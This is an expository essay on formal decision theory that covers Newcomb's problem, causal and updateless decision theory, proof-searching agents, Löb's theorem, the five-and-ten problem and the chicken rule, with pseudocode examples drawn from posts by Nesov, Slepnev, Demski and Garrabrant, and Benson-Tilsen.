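To support replacing both, Drescher gives an example about the distant past. A state of the universe has property P if the laws of physics imply that Drescher's right hand is raised exactly a billion years later. In a deterministic universe, Drescher can raise that hand now and so ensure that the state a billion years ago had property P. Raising it doesn't change or cause anything in the past. Drescher concludes that we have a choice about some things we cannot cause, including the contents of the closed box.

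Someone who takes both boxes can accept everything said about the raised hand and still deny that it gives us a reason to act. On this view, Newcomb's problem is rigged to punish rational people, like an exam that gives points only for wrong answers. Drescher replies that the chooser, unlike a student taking that exam, knows about the rigging and can take it into account.

### Intervention and the prisoner's dilemma with a copy

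Replacing a single call corresponds to what the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls an intervention. Pearl represents a situation as a causal graph, in which each variable is a node and arrows run from causes to effects. To find what would happen if the agent took action *a*, we cut the arrows leading into the action's node, set the node to *a*, and follow the arrows leading out. In Newcomb's problem, no arrow leads from the action to the prediction, so the prediction does not change. McCarthy's disconnected wires work the same way.

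Causal decision theory, which recommends the action whose effects are best, can use interventions to evaluate actions. Soares and Fallenstein test it on a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic agents. Each agent either cooperates or defects, without communicating. The first agent's payoffs are:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

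An intervention on the first agent's action leaves the copy alone. If the copy cooperates with probability *p*, the expected payoffs are:

- Cooperate: 2*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 2*p*
- Defect: 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1

Defecting comes out ahead by exactly 1, whatever *p* is. If we change both agents' actions together, cooperating pays 2 and defecting pays 1.

The two agents always do the same thing, so the payoffs of 3 and 0 can never occur. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that causal reasoning neglects logical constraints that are not causal. Many decision theorists disagree and hold that defecting against a perfect copy is rational. An agent that knows how both will reason can predict that both will defect and get 1 each. Defenders of causal decision theory reply that if that agent alone had cooperated, it would have got 0. Both sides calculate the payoffs correctly, but they disagree about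 whether a combination that logic rules out should matter to the choice.

This matters even when the copy is imperfect. Soares and Fallenstein also describe an opponent that does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. If we let the opponent's action vary with the agent's, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. With these payoffs, cooperating is better whenever the two actions match more than three quarters of the time.

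*Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* proposes a way to write causal decision theory (CDT) as code. The agent runs through the world program and treats every computation it can't finish simulating as an unknown quantity. It then picks its own output, given some probability distribution over the unknowns. Comments under the proposal point out that if the world calls the same function twice, even this agent recognizes both calls as its own and cooperates with its copy. To get the usual causal answer, the programmer has to give the copy's function a different name, even though its code is identical, so the recommended action depends on how the functions are named.

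### Hidden copies and missing boundaries

Replacing calls works only if we can find them. In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov rewrites Newcomb's problem so that the predictor runs another program:

```
def world2():
    closed = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    extra  = 1000 if agent() == 2 else 0
    return closed + extra
```

A commenter under the post asked why the agent couldn't replace its own call with each action in turn and simulate the world. The reply pointed to world2(), where the program agent2() always returns the same value as agent() but need not resemble it in any other way. Searching for the agent's name or code finds only the second line, so a loop that substitutes actions only there would rank taking both boxes first.

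A better search would help in some cases, such as when a copy differs only in its variable names. But no algorithm can determine, for every pair of programs, whether they return the same value. Some predictors also don't contain a copy. Soares and Fallenstein note that another agent may base its decision on an imperfect model of this one, and then it isn't clear which part of that model we should change.

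Stating the problem with the action as an explicit parameter doesn't help either. Nesov's version, world3(action), takes the agent's action as a parameter but still computes the prediction with agent2(). The parameter makes it easy to assume that only the action depends on the agent's decision. Nesov recommends plugging the agent into the parameter, forgetting where it was plugged in, and working out from scratch what depends on what.

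The other difficulty is that the physical world has no function calls. An accurate description of a robot is in terms of transistors or still smaller parts, and no single node in it is "the robot's action". Soares and Fallenstein add that an agent might spread itself over several machines, which makes it even harder to say where the agent ends.

McCarthy saw this problem too, and illustrated it with two Martians watching people in a room. One treats each person as a separate part, while the other groups all the heads into one part and all the bodies into another. The two descriptions give different answers about what each part can do.

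McCarthy argued that the first Martian's description is better, because each head interacts much more with its own body than with other heads. He also gave a rough counting argument that few systems split into parts that exchange few signals, so a system that splits well one way rarely splits equally well another way. This is a good reason to draw the boundary around a person or a robot. But two copies in separate rooms exchange no signals, so they count as separate parts under the same test, which gives no reason to change their outputs together.

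### Controlling a program that has no input

Nesov's own proposal does without replacement. The agent leaves world2() as it is and reasons about what it returns. Suppose the agent knows that agent2() and agent() have the same output:

1. If agent() = 1, then agent2() = 1, so the closed box holds $1,000,000 and the agent gets nothing extra. Therefore world2() = 1,000,000.
2. If agent() = 2, then agent2() = 2, so the closed box is empty and the agent gets the extra $1,000. Therefore world2() = 1,000.

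The agent included the prediction in its reasoning because it knew a fact about the prediction, and it did not have to locate any call sites. It could use any other fact that links its output to the world in the same way. Nesov calls this *ambient control* because the agent influences the world from wherever such links exist instead of from one marked location.

In Nesov's account, the agent controls world2(), whose output cannot vary, by determining its own output. The agent usually can't work out beforehand whether a statement such as "agent() = 1" is true, but it can make the statement true by what it returns. When it returns 1, "agent() = 1" becomes a fact that it can rely on, and together with line 1 this gives world2() = 1,000,000.

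Lines 1 and 2 are material conditionals, so if the agent returns 1, line 2 and "if agent() = 2, then world2() = 5,000,000" are both true, because agent() = 2 is false. Nesov's method therefore needs a way to find line 2 without also finding absurd conditionals like the other one. For this, Nesov has the agent look for proofs.

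## Ranking actions by searching for proofs

Nesov's account builds on the agent in Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. As Nesov recounts in *Controlling Constant Programs*, Wei Dai's earlier proposal, UDT, left the task of inferring what follows from each action to an unspecified "mathematical intuition module". Slepnev replaced the module with a search for proofs. LessWrong's short entry *Ambient decision theory* describes a variant of UDT that replaces the module with first-order logic, the kind of logic PA is written in.

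In the notation used so far, Slepnev's agent looks like this:

```
def agent():
    best_action, best_payoff = 2, -infinity
    for proof in all_proofs(N):
        if proof ends in "if agent() = a, then world() = u":
            if u > best_payoff:
                best_action, best_payoff = a, u
    return best_action
```

The function all_proofs(N) lists every valid PA proof of at most N symbols, and *a* and *u* are the numbers in the proof's last line. The agent has the code of both programs, including its own. A theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can work with a complete description of itself. If the search finds nothing relevant, the agent needs a default. Slepnev suggested zero or a random action, and the version above takes both boxes.

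The loop works like the chess program's, except that it gets each payoff from a theorem instead of computing it. It never runs world(), because world() would call agent(), which would run world() again, and so on forever. The search always ends, since there are only finitely many proofs of length N or less, so two copies playing a prisoner's dilemma would not run forever, contrary to what one commenter thought. It is still hopelessly slow, because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with N. Slepnev writes that the algorithm can be implemented in any ordinary programming language, but adds in the comments that it is completely impractical.

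### Why the agent takes one box

For the Newcomb program with two calls to agent(), PA has short proofs of two conditionals:

- If agent() = 1, then world() = 1,000,000.
- If agent() = 2, then world() = 1,000.

Both proofs use only the code of world(). Let L be the length of the longer one, and suppose that N is at least L. Then the agent takes one box, for the following reasons:

1. The search finds the first conditional, so the highest payoff it finds, *m*, is at least 1,000,000.
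2. The agent returns the action that goes with *m*, which we can call *b*. This makes "agent() = *b*" true.
3. PA proves "if agent() = *b*, then world() = *m*", since the search found a proof of it. PA also proves "agent() = *b*", because the agent halts and PA can follow its run. PA therefore proves "world() = *m*".
4. PA also proves what world() actually returns. If PA is consistent, that value must be *m*.
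5. If *b* were 2, world() would return only 1,000. So *b* is 1, and the agent gets 1,000,000.

The argument doesn't require the other conditionals to be informative. Even if the search also found a proof that taking one box pays nothing, the agent would keep the higher figure. In the discussion under the 2012 post *A model of UDT without proof limits*, Slepnev agrees that in a long enough search the intended proofs "kill" the misleading ones, and says this was the idea behind the 2010 agent.

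### Why it never reaches the contradiction

Slepnev writes that most of the agent's theorems are "based on false premises". A commenter objected that the agent uses no false premises, only conditionals whose "if" part is false. The commenter is right about the logic, because the agent does not add "agent() = 2" to its axioms. A proof of the second conditional assumes it temporarily, derives "world() = 1,000", and then drops the assumption and keeps only the conditional. Another commenter compared this to the writer Douglas Hofstadter's "Fantasy Rule".

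But PA refutes "agent() = 2", so someone who made this assumption and kept reasoning for long enough would derive a contradiction. The agent does not, because of what it would do if it found one. Suppose that the search could find a second payoff for taking both boxes, with a proof no longer than L of "if agent() = 2, then world() = 0". Then:

1. Since world() cannot return both 1,000 and 0, PA refutes "agent() = 2". Nesov makes the same calculation for a similar agent in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012), and finds that the refutation is only a few steps longer than 2L.
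2. PA can now prove "if agent() = 2, then world() = 2,000,000" in a few more lines, because anything follows from a refuted assumption.
3. If N is large enough to include this proof, the highest payoff the search finds is at least 2,000,000.
4. By the earlier argument, world() returns the highest payoff found. But this world never pays more than 1,000,000 when both calls return the same action, as they always do.

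So if PA is consistent, no such proof exists. The same steps rule out any refutation of either action that leaves room for the extra lines in step 2. A comment under *Controlling Constant Programs* gives a more general argument. An agent that proves it will take one action has also refuted the others, so if the length limit leaves room for a longer proof, it can prove an enormous payoff for one of them and take that action instead.

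PA's refutations of "agent() = 2" must therefore all be too long for the search to use. The most obvious one records the agent's entire run, so it is far longer than N, because the run examines every proof up to that length. Formalizing the argument for one-boxing in PA would give a shorter refutation, but this needs the assumption that PA is consistent.

Assuming consistency only up to some proof length would be enough, and theories can sometimes prove that much about themselves. A comment under *A model of UDT without proof limits* cites such a result for ZF, a standard axiom system for set theory. For each number n, ZF proves that no contradiction has a proof of length n or less, and the length of ZF's proof of this grows only polynomially with n. So the theorem about PA's full consistency is only part of the explanation. Proofs of the agent's choice exist, but the agent acts before it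 can use one.

### What the search requires

The argument works only if N is large enough to include the proof about the best action. This is easy in the Newcomb program, but a world with a long computation on one branch needs a longer proof. If the predictor runs a different program, as in world2(), N must also be large enough to include a proof that the two programs return the same value. The agent cannot always tell that N is too low, since it may find a payoff for one action and nothing for the other.

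The world's payoff must also depend only on what the agent returns. A world program that reads the agent's code, or measures how long it runs, could single out this agent and penalize it. Slepnev points out that no agent can do well in every such world.

Ranking actions by proof search is also harder when the outcome depends on another agent. In a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of an agent, the agent can prove that both return the same action without knowing which one. This may no longer work if the players' payoffs differ even slightly, which Slepnev says "breaks everything". The agent may then have to predict the other player's choice, which requires proving that the other player's search finds no proof of a higher payoff. That proof again requires assuming consistency.

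Slepnev also doubts that a better algorithm could handle every game. If a payoff-maximizing program played well against itself in all of them, its results would give a single correct answer to every bargaining problem, including how two people should divide a gain. Game theorists have long looked for such an answer, and Slepnev thinks it is very unlikely to exist. This doubt about games in general does not affect the argument about a single agent in Newcomb's problem.

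### What the conditional about the other action means

Suppose the search finds that action 1 yields 5 and action 2 yields 1,000. The agent takes action 2, and the argument above guarantees that it gets 1,000. A commenter under the 2010 post noted that there is no similar guarantee that the agent would have got 5 by taking action 1. The commenter thought the claim about action 1 had no clear meaning except that the search found the theorem, but did not expect this to cause bad choices unless the world was so complicated that the proofs became too long.

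This reading is enough for the correctness argument, but the proofs in the Newcomb case show more. They use only the code of world(), so they also apply to any other program put in the agent's place. If we replaced the agent with one that returns 2, world() would return 1,000, which we could check by running the new program. The conditional about the untaken action is vacuously true of the actual agent, but its proof also establishes a general fact that is not vacuous.

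We cannot always read the conditional this way, because some proofs depend on the agent's own code. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* gives an example. In slightly different notation, the two programs are:

```
def world():
    if agent() == 1:
        if PA is consistent: return 10
        return 0
    return 5

def agent():
    if PA proves "if agent() = 1, then world() = 10": return 1
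    return 2
```

Both programs need an oracle, since no algorithm can check the conditions about PA in every case. PA is consistent, so it seems obvious that the agent would get 10 if it took action 1. But PA proves that it would get 0:

1. Suppose the agent takes action 1. According to its code, PA then proves "if agent() = 1, then world() = 10".
2. PA can check that proof, so PA also proves that the agent takes action 1.
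3. PA therefore proves that world() returns 10. This happens only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, PA is then inconsistent, and world() returns 0.

All of this reasoning can take place within PA. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. The conditional about action 1 is not proved by explosion, because PA never proves that the agent does not take action 1. If it did, it would also prove that action 1 yields 10, and the agent would take it.

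The post concludes that we should trust the intuition that the agent would not have got 0. This seems right, because PA's consistency does not depend on what this agent does. A proof can therefore connect an action to a payoff without showing what the action would have caused.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

An agent that can't prove what its actions lead to might instead use a function that estimates the probability of each statement of the form "if agent() = a, then world() = u". It multiplies each payoff u by its probability, adds up the results for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. The malicious adviser described earlier comes from a comment about this idea.

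The adviser is such a function. It gives 99% probability to a payoff of 1 for action 1, which really pays 1,000, and to a payoff of 5 for action 2. Suppose it puts the remaining 1% on a payoff of 5 for action 1 and a payoff of 1 for action 2. The totals are:

- Action 1: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 1.04
- Action 2: 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.96

The agent therefore takes action 2. This result depends on where the function puts the last 1%. If the function put that 1% on 1,000 for action 1, action 1 would be worth 10.99 and the agent would take it.

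A proof-searching agent in the same world finds the short proof that action 1 yields 1,000, takes action 1, and gets 1,000. This makes "If the agent takes action 1, it gets 1" false. The adviser's statement was true only because the agent believed it and acted on it. Slepnev responded that the distinction between truth and provability seems to be "the heart of decision theory".

Another commenter tried to combine proofs with uncertainty. The agent would look for proofs of "if X and agent() = a, then world() = u", where X is any unproved assumption. It would give more weight to payoffs that need only a short X. Slepnev pointed out that X could be the statement "false". Every payoff follows from that, so the weighted totals are meaningless.

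### Going through outcomes from best to worst

Soares and Fallenstein present UDT as a proof search in a different order. Their procedure takes descriptions of a world and an agent, and a list of possible outcomes:

```
def recommend(world, agent):
    for u in outcomes, from best to worst:
        for a in actions:
            if PA proves "if agent() = a, then world() = u": return a
    return the first action
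```

The procedure sets no limit on proof length, so it needs a halting oracle to determine whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best action, not to write a practical program. Like Nesov's method, the procedure doesn't require anyone to locate the copies of the agent first.

In the prisoner's dilemma between two copies, the possible outcomes are 3, 2, 1 and 0. An agent that follows the procedure to evaluate its own options checks these statements:

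| Statement | Does PA prove it? |
|---|---|
| If the agent cooperates, it gets 3 | No |
| If the agent defects, it gets 3 | No |
| If the agent cooperates, it gets 2 | Yes |

It stops at the third statement and cooperates. The first two answers are not obvious, because even though two copies can never reach the outcome 3, PA would prove either statement if it could prove that the agent doesn't take the action in that statement.

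This is what goes wrong with the earlier program that always returns Low, where High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that High and Med each lead to 3, but does not prove this for Low. The procedure therefore stops in its first round and recommends whichever of High and Med comes first in the list of actions:

| Order of actions | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Med, High, Low | Med |
| High, Med, Low | High |
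| Low, Med, High | Med |

In the second row, the procedure gives the right answer for the wrong reason. Swapping the payoffs of High and Med would not change any of the recommendations.

The procedure works better when the agent it evaluates is the procedure itself. Assume that PA is sound, and suppose it refuted one of this agent's actions, *a*:

1. PA would prove that *a* leads to the best outcome on the list.
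2. In its first round, the agent would return either *a* or an earlier action that PA also connects to the best outcome.
3. It would not return *a*, since PA has proved that it doesn't and PA is sound.
4. It would therefore return some other action, and PA's proof that this action leads to the best outcome would have a true "if" part. The agent would really get the best outcome.

So either the agent gets the best outcome on the list, or PA refutes none of its actions and explosion never affects the ranking. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best outcome on the list is 3, which two copies of the agent cannot reach, so cooperating and defecting are both consistent with PA even though the agent always cooperates. PA does refute the untaken action of Slepnev's 2010 agent, by a proof that the agent cannot use. The difference comes from the oracle, because PA cannot prove what happens at every step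 of a run that consults one.

Soares and Fallenstein credit the result about self-evaluation to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced Benson-Tilsen's paper on the subject in *New report* (2014). The paper gives an algorithm for predicting such agents when they search in a simple order that they know.

Even then, the agent finds only the best outcome that PA can prove it will get. If the world involves chance, there may be no proof that any action leads to a particular outcome. If other agents are also searching for proofs about what this agent will do, PA may be too weak to prove what follows from this agent's actions. A program without an oracle also has to stop searching at some point, possibly before it reaches the proof about its best action. A valid proof can then lead it to take a worse action, as Slepnev describes in *An example of self-fulfilling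 spurious proofs in UDT* (2012).

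## Valid proofs that mislead the agent, and a rule that blocks them

A valid proof can lead an agent to a worse action when the agent's response to the proof makes the proved statement true. Suppose an agent finds a proof of "if I take the ten-dollar bill, I get nothing" and therefore takes the five. Because the agent doesn't take the ten, the conditional is vacuously true, and the proof can be valid. A theorem about provability explains how such a proof can exist even though the statement seems to become true only after the agent finds the proof.

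### Löb's theorem

In 1952, the logician Leon Henkin asked whether PA proves sentences that assert their own provability in PA. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts, Martin Löb answered with a more general result. Write □P for the arithmetical statement that PA proves P, and read the arrow as the material conditional. Löb's theorem is:

> If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

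PA can also prove this theorem about itself, in the form □(□P → P) → □P. The theorem implies that PA proves Henkin's sentences, because each such sentence P is equivalent to □P and PA therefore proves □P → P.

Because PA is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, □P → P is true for every P. Surprisingly, PA proves this conditional only when it also proves P. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case where P is "0 = 1". The conditional then amounts to "PA is consistent", so PA proves its own consistency only if it also proves that 0 = 1.

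The proof relies on three facts about provability in PA:

- If PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
- PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- PA proves □A → □□A.

Suppose that PA proves □P → P. Then:

1. There is a sentence B for which PA proves that B is equivalent to □B → P. (Gödel's method for building self-referring sentences provides it. B amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then P".)
2. PA proves □B → □(□B → P). (This follows from line 1 and the first two facts.)
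3. PA proves □B → (□□B → □P). (This follows from line 2 and the second fact.)
4. PA proves □B → □P. (This follows from line 3, because □B implies □□B by the third fact.)
5. PA proves □B → P. (This follows from line 4 and the assumption.)
6. PA proves B. (By line 1, B is equivalent to line 5's conditional.)
7. PA proves □B, by the first fact, and therefore proves P, by line 5.

### The five-and-ten problem

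The theorem matters here because an agent's own code can make □P → P provable. This happens if a proof of P would cause the agent to act in a way that makes P true. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate it with an agent for the five-or-ten world, shown here in slightly different notation:

```
def agent():
    for proof in all_proofs(N):
        if proof ends in "if agent() = 5, then world() = x,
                          and if agent() = 10, then world() = y":
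            if x > y: return 5
    return 10
```

This agent takes the five only if it has proved that the five pays more. The five pays less, so we would expect the search to find no such proof and the agent to take the ten by default. But let P be the statement "if agent() = 5, then world() = 5, and if agent() = 10, then world() = 0". Then:

1. Suppose that PA proves P. The agent finds a proof that the five pays more, and returns 5.
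2. The world program then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not return 10, so the second half of P is vacuously true.
4. PA can follow this reasoning, so PA proves □P → P.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds a proof that the five pays more and takes the five.

The search has a length limit, so a strict version of the argument needs a variant of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. If N is large enough, the agent always takes the five. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of P *spurious*, since it shows that the ten has a low value only because the agent takes the five. More thought or experience would not correct the error. The agent gets the $5 it expected and never takes the ten, so it never finds out what the ten pays.

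The same argument fails for the opposite statement, that the ten pays 10 and the five pays 0. Readers raised this case in the discussion under Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), the forum version of part of their survey. The argument fails because the agent returns 5 if it finds one suitable proof, but returns 10 only if it finds no proof that the five pays more. PA cannot prove that no such proof exists, because that would mean proving its own consistency.

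We could treat the bills equally by having the agent act on the first proof it finds about both payoffs, whichever bill the proof shows to be better. The agent's choice then depends on the order of the search. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the ten, because non-spurious proofs about such a simple world are very short. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the world becomes harder to predict. If we replace the world program with an equivalent but more complicated one, the shortest proof will be spurious. Demski comments that people who build theorem provers don't usually expect the search order to affect which theorems are true.

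### Finishing the search

The agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* avoids this problem because it examines every proof up to the limit before it acts and then takes the action with the highest payoff. As in Newcomb's problem, if the search found a second, misleading payoff for an action, it would soon find an enormous payoff for the same action too. So if PA is consistent and N is large enough, the search finds no proof that taking the ten yields 0.

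An agent that stops early loses this protection. It may have found "the ten pays 0" but not yet the proofs that would outweigh it. A limit on proof length ensures that the search ends, but someone has to choose the limit. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* calls it a "magic constant" that nobody can derive from the world program alone. If the limit is too low, the agent may not find the better action's payoff.

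Another approach is to recognize spurious proofs and discard them. A commenter under the same post suggested rejecting "if P then Q" when there is a shorter proof of not-P or of Q. Slepnev replied that a maliciously chosen formal system could defeat this test by making some proofs longer than others.

The commenter also suggested trusting any conditional that PA can prove without using the agent's code. This works for the Newcomb program, but an agent needs its own code to recognize a disguised copy of itself, such as agent2(), so the test would reject some of the proofs that make this kind of agent interesting.

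### Handing the agent a proof

Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* separates the agent from the program that searches for proofs. The agent receives a proof as input and checks it. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, it works out what to do on its own.

A proof cannot mention the agent's response to that same proof, because it would have to contain a complete copy of itself and more. Slepnev gets around this by having a program Q() generate the proof, since Q's code can be much shorter than its output:

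```
def world():
    if agent(Q()) == 1: return 5
    return 10

def agent(proof):
    if proof is a valid proof that some action a pays u
       and that any other action pays at most u:
        return a
    work out what to do some other way
```

The agent gets 5 for taking action 1 and 10 for doing anything else. Let X be the statement "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 5, and if it does anything else, it gets at most 5". Q() searches all possible proofs until it finds one of X, then returns it. If X is provable, Q() finds the proof, the agent takes action 1, and X is true. PA can prove this implication from the code, so by Löb's theorem X is provable. The agent therefore receives a valid proof that action 1 is best, takes it, and gets 5 instead of 10.

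The malicious adviser described earlier misled an agent with true statements, which suggested that agents should ask for proofs. Q() shows that asking for proofs is not enough. Slepnev concludes that valid mathematical arguments can make an agent that does so choose arbitrary actions, depending on which arguments it receives.

This can happen even if nobody designs Q() maliciously. Suppose the branch of world() that returns 10 first does a long computation. The genuine proof about that branch gets longer, but the spurious proof for action 1 need not involve the branch, so it stays about the same length. A programmer who sensibly has the search start with actions that are likely to have short proofs may then end up with the spurious one. Slepnev adds that if the slow branch returned 0 instead of 10, the agent might take the right action because of a spurious proof, and a test of its behavior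 would not reveal the fault.

### Whether anyone would write such an agent

A commenter under *Decision Theory* argued that the five-and-ten agent has no fault to explain, because it is programmed to return 5 if a certain kind of proof exists, and such a proof does exist. The program contains no instruction to maximize the agent's payoff. On this view, anyone who wants the ten should write a different program.

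Demski replied that people had seriously proposed something like this agent, and that it looks reasonable to anyone who hasn't thought about spurious proofs. He also considers it a poor description of how people reason about the two bills. In the survey, Demski and Garrabrant say they use the example because it is unclear how to work out the consequences of an action, even when everything about the world is known and the agent only has to pick the larger amount of money. They say they are not worried that intelligent machines will go wrong because of inferences about their own actions.

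The commenter is right that the example doesn't show proof-searching agents fail in general, since Slepnev's 2010 agent takes the ten. But that agent succeeds because of a detail in its search, and a programmer couldn't tell from the ordinary idea of a valid proof that the detail matters.

Another reader asked why people have no trouble taking the ten. Demski answered that people who know they will take the ten may also make absurd predictions about taking the five, such as "I would have to be blind". These predictions do no harm, because they still make the five look bad. The formal agent makes an absurd prediction about the better option, which keeps it from taking that option.

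### The chicken rule

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* prevents spurious proofs by adding an instruction at the start of the agent's program. If PA proves that the agent will not take some action, the agent takes it immediately. Slepnev calls this playing chicken with the universe, after the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. Nesov, who worked out the rule in 2011, put it as "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". In slightly different notation, the agent is:

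```
def agent():
    for a in actions:
        if PA proves "agent() is not a": return a
    for a in actions:
        payoff[a] = some u for which PA proves
                    "if agent() = a, then world() = u"
    return the action with the highest payoff
```

The agent consults a halting oracle, so the program needs no limit on proof length. If PA proves no payoff for some action, Slepnev instructs the agent to "break down and cry because the universe is unfair". In the Newcomb program, where action 1 is taking one box and action 2 is taking both, PA proves a payoff for each action.

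**Lemma 1.** PA proves "if agent() = 1, then world() = 1,000,000" and "if agent() = 2, then world() = 1,000". Both follow from the code of world(), whatever the agent's code is.

**Lemma 2.** If PA is sound, it proves no other payoff for either action. Suppose, for example, that PA proved "if agent() = 1, then world() = 42". Together with Lemma 1, this would refute "agent() = 1". The first loop would then find a refuted action and return it. PA would have proved that the agent doesn't take the action it takes, which a sound theory cannot do. The same reasoning applies to action 2.

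The agent therefore takes one box:

1. The first loop returns nothing, because PA is sound.
2. The second loop finds a payoff of 1,000,000 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2. By Lemma 2, it cannot find any others.
3. The agent returns 1, and world() returns 1,000,000.

Slepnev writes that the proof carries over to other simple problems, such as the prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the agent. He originally said a failure of Lemma 2 would make PA inconsistent, but changed this to "unsound" when a reader pointed out that PA might not be able to prove what the agent does. PA cannot prove Lemma 2, because that too would amount to proving its own consistency.

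The rule seems to tell the agent to do something it has been proved not to do. A commenter under *Decision Theory* objected that an agent cannot act against its own algorithm. Nesov answered that a programmer can write any response to a prediction into the algorithm, including doing the opposite. The situation that triggers the response then never occurs, but the code for it still matters because it limits what anyone can correctly predict about the agent. The oracle agent never runs the rule's instruction, but Lemma 2 depends on that instruction being in the code.

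### What the untaken option looks like

With the chicken rule, a sound theory cannot refute any of the agent's actions. Both "agent() = 1" and "agent() = 2" are consistent with PA, even though the agent is deterministic and only the first is true. The argument that only one action is consistent fails because PA cannot verify every step of a run that consults an oracle.

Gödel also proved that every consistent theory of this kind has a *model*, a mathematical structure in which all its axioms are true. PA therefore has a model in which the agent takes both boxes. The agent has the same code in that model, so something else must be different.

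The difference is that, besides 0, 1, 2 and so on, the model contains "nonstandard" numbers larger than all of these. The statement "PA proves S" means that some number encodes a proof of S. In the model, a nonstandard number can meet this description even if S has no real proof. The "proof" it encodes has infinitely many steps, so nobody could write it down or check it.

The agent returns 2, taking both boxes, only if it finds a refutation of "agent() = 2" in the first loop. The only other place it could return 2 is the last line. If it reaches that line, PA has refuted neither action, so each action has only the payoff in Lemma 1 and the agent returns 1. PA can prove all of this, so in every model of PA where the agent takes both boxes, it does so because the oracle reports a proof that it won't. It still gets $1,000 in those models, because PA proves that payoff and everything PA proves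 is true in all its models.

A comment under Slepnev's post describes the chicken rule as a way to turn a theory of the actual world into a consistent theory for each action. The commenter later found this less interesting, because replacing the agent with an equivalent program that PA can't analyze has the same effect. But the chicken rule is part of the agent's code, so every copy has it, which avoids the earlier problem of having to find all the copies.

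### How the order of the search determines the action

Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with known search order* (2014) examines an oracle agent without the rule. For each action, the agent goes through a list of possible payoffs in a fixed order and stores the first one that PA can prove for that action. It then takes the action with the highest stored payoff. The world is simple enough for PA to prove each action's actual payoff.

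If PA doesn't refute an action, the agent stores its true payoff. If PA does refute it, every payoff is provable, so the agent stores whichever one is first on its list. Only the true payoffs and the first payoffs on the lists therefore matter. With two actions, and leaving ties aside, the agent takes the worse one exactly when two conditions hold:

- The worse action's true payoff is higher than the first payoff listed for the better action.
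- The first payoff listed for the worse action is also higher than the first payoff listed for the better action.

Here is the result for the five-or-ten world if the lists contain 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20:

| First payoff listed for the five | First payoff listed for the ten | What the agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | The five |
| 0 | 1 | The ten |
| 20 | 20 | The ten |

In the first row, suppose PA proves that the agent doesn't take the ten. The agent then stores 0 for the ten and 5 for the five, so it doesn't take the ten. By Löb's theorem, PA does prove that the agent doesn't take the ten.

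In the second row, suppose PA proves that the agent doesn't take the five. The agent then stores 0 for the five and either 10 or 1 for the ten, so it takes the ten. Löb's theorem applies again, and the agent makes the right choice because of a spurious proof that the five pays nothing.

If PA refuted only one action in the third row, that action would look best and the agent would take it. If PA refuted both, the agent would still have to take one. A sound theory therefore refutes neither, and the agent compares the true payoffs.

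Putting the highest possible payoff first thus has the same effect as the chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen proves that no other search order guarantees the best available payoff for agents of this kind. If the lists start lower, let A be the action whose first listed payoff is the lowest. If another action's actual payoff is higher than that figure, the agent never takes A, however high A's actual payoff is.

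Löb's theorem applies here because PA can prove in what order the agent searches. The order matters because the agent might find a different proof first, so the existence of a proof is not enough to show that the agent will act on it.

A stronger theorem from November 2014 covers any agent that consults an oracle about which payoffs PA can prove for which actions, provided that the agent halts for every possible pattern of oracle answers. If such an agent gets the best payoff in every world that just assigns a payoff to each action, it must play chicken against each action in turn and then take the one with the highest provable payoff. Suppose there is an action that the agent isn't committed to taking when PA proves it won't. PA can prove this lack of commitment from the agent's code and then, by Löb's theorem, prove that the agent doesn't take the action. This proof doesn't depend on the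 action's payoff, so the agent passes up the action even in a world where it has the highest payoff.

The theorem applies to one agent in a world that PA can analyze, so it doesn't cover several agents that consult oracles about one another. It also may not cover agents that don't always halt.

Benson-Tilsen is not satisfied with the rule, even though the results support it. An agent that uses it seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and might delete the rule if it could rewrite its own code. The rule also does not carry over easily to agents that use probabilities. The natural version is to take any action to which the agent assigns probability zero, but this may only raise the probability from zero to an infinitely small number.

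### A version without an oracle

*Threatening to do the impossible* (2023) describes an agent that can run on an ordinary computer. For each action, the agent searches PA's proofs in order of length until it finds one that shows the action's payoff. If it finds a proof that it won't take the action, it takes the action immediately. The author came up with this rule independently and added a note after Nesov pointed out that it was already known as the chicken rule.

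Suppose the shortest proof of any payoff for an action has length n. If PA had a refutation of the action of length n or less, the agent would find it and take the action. Because this run is finite, PA could also prove that the agent takes the action, so PA would be inconsistent. Any refutation must therefore be longer than n. A proof that uses the principle of explosion contains a refutation, so it is too long to be the one the agent acts on. The author suggests continuing the search for refutations to a length of about n + 100, to leave a margin.

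This agent's search ends only if PA proves some payoff for every action. The post also jokingly offers a version for people, in which a person considers each option in turn but has to jump into a lake if they ever conclude "I would definitely not jump into that lake".

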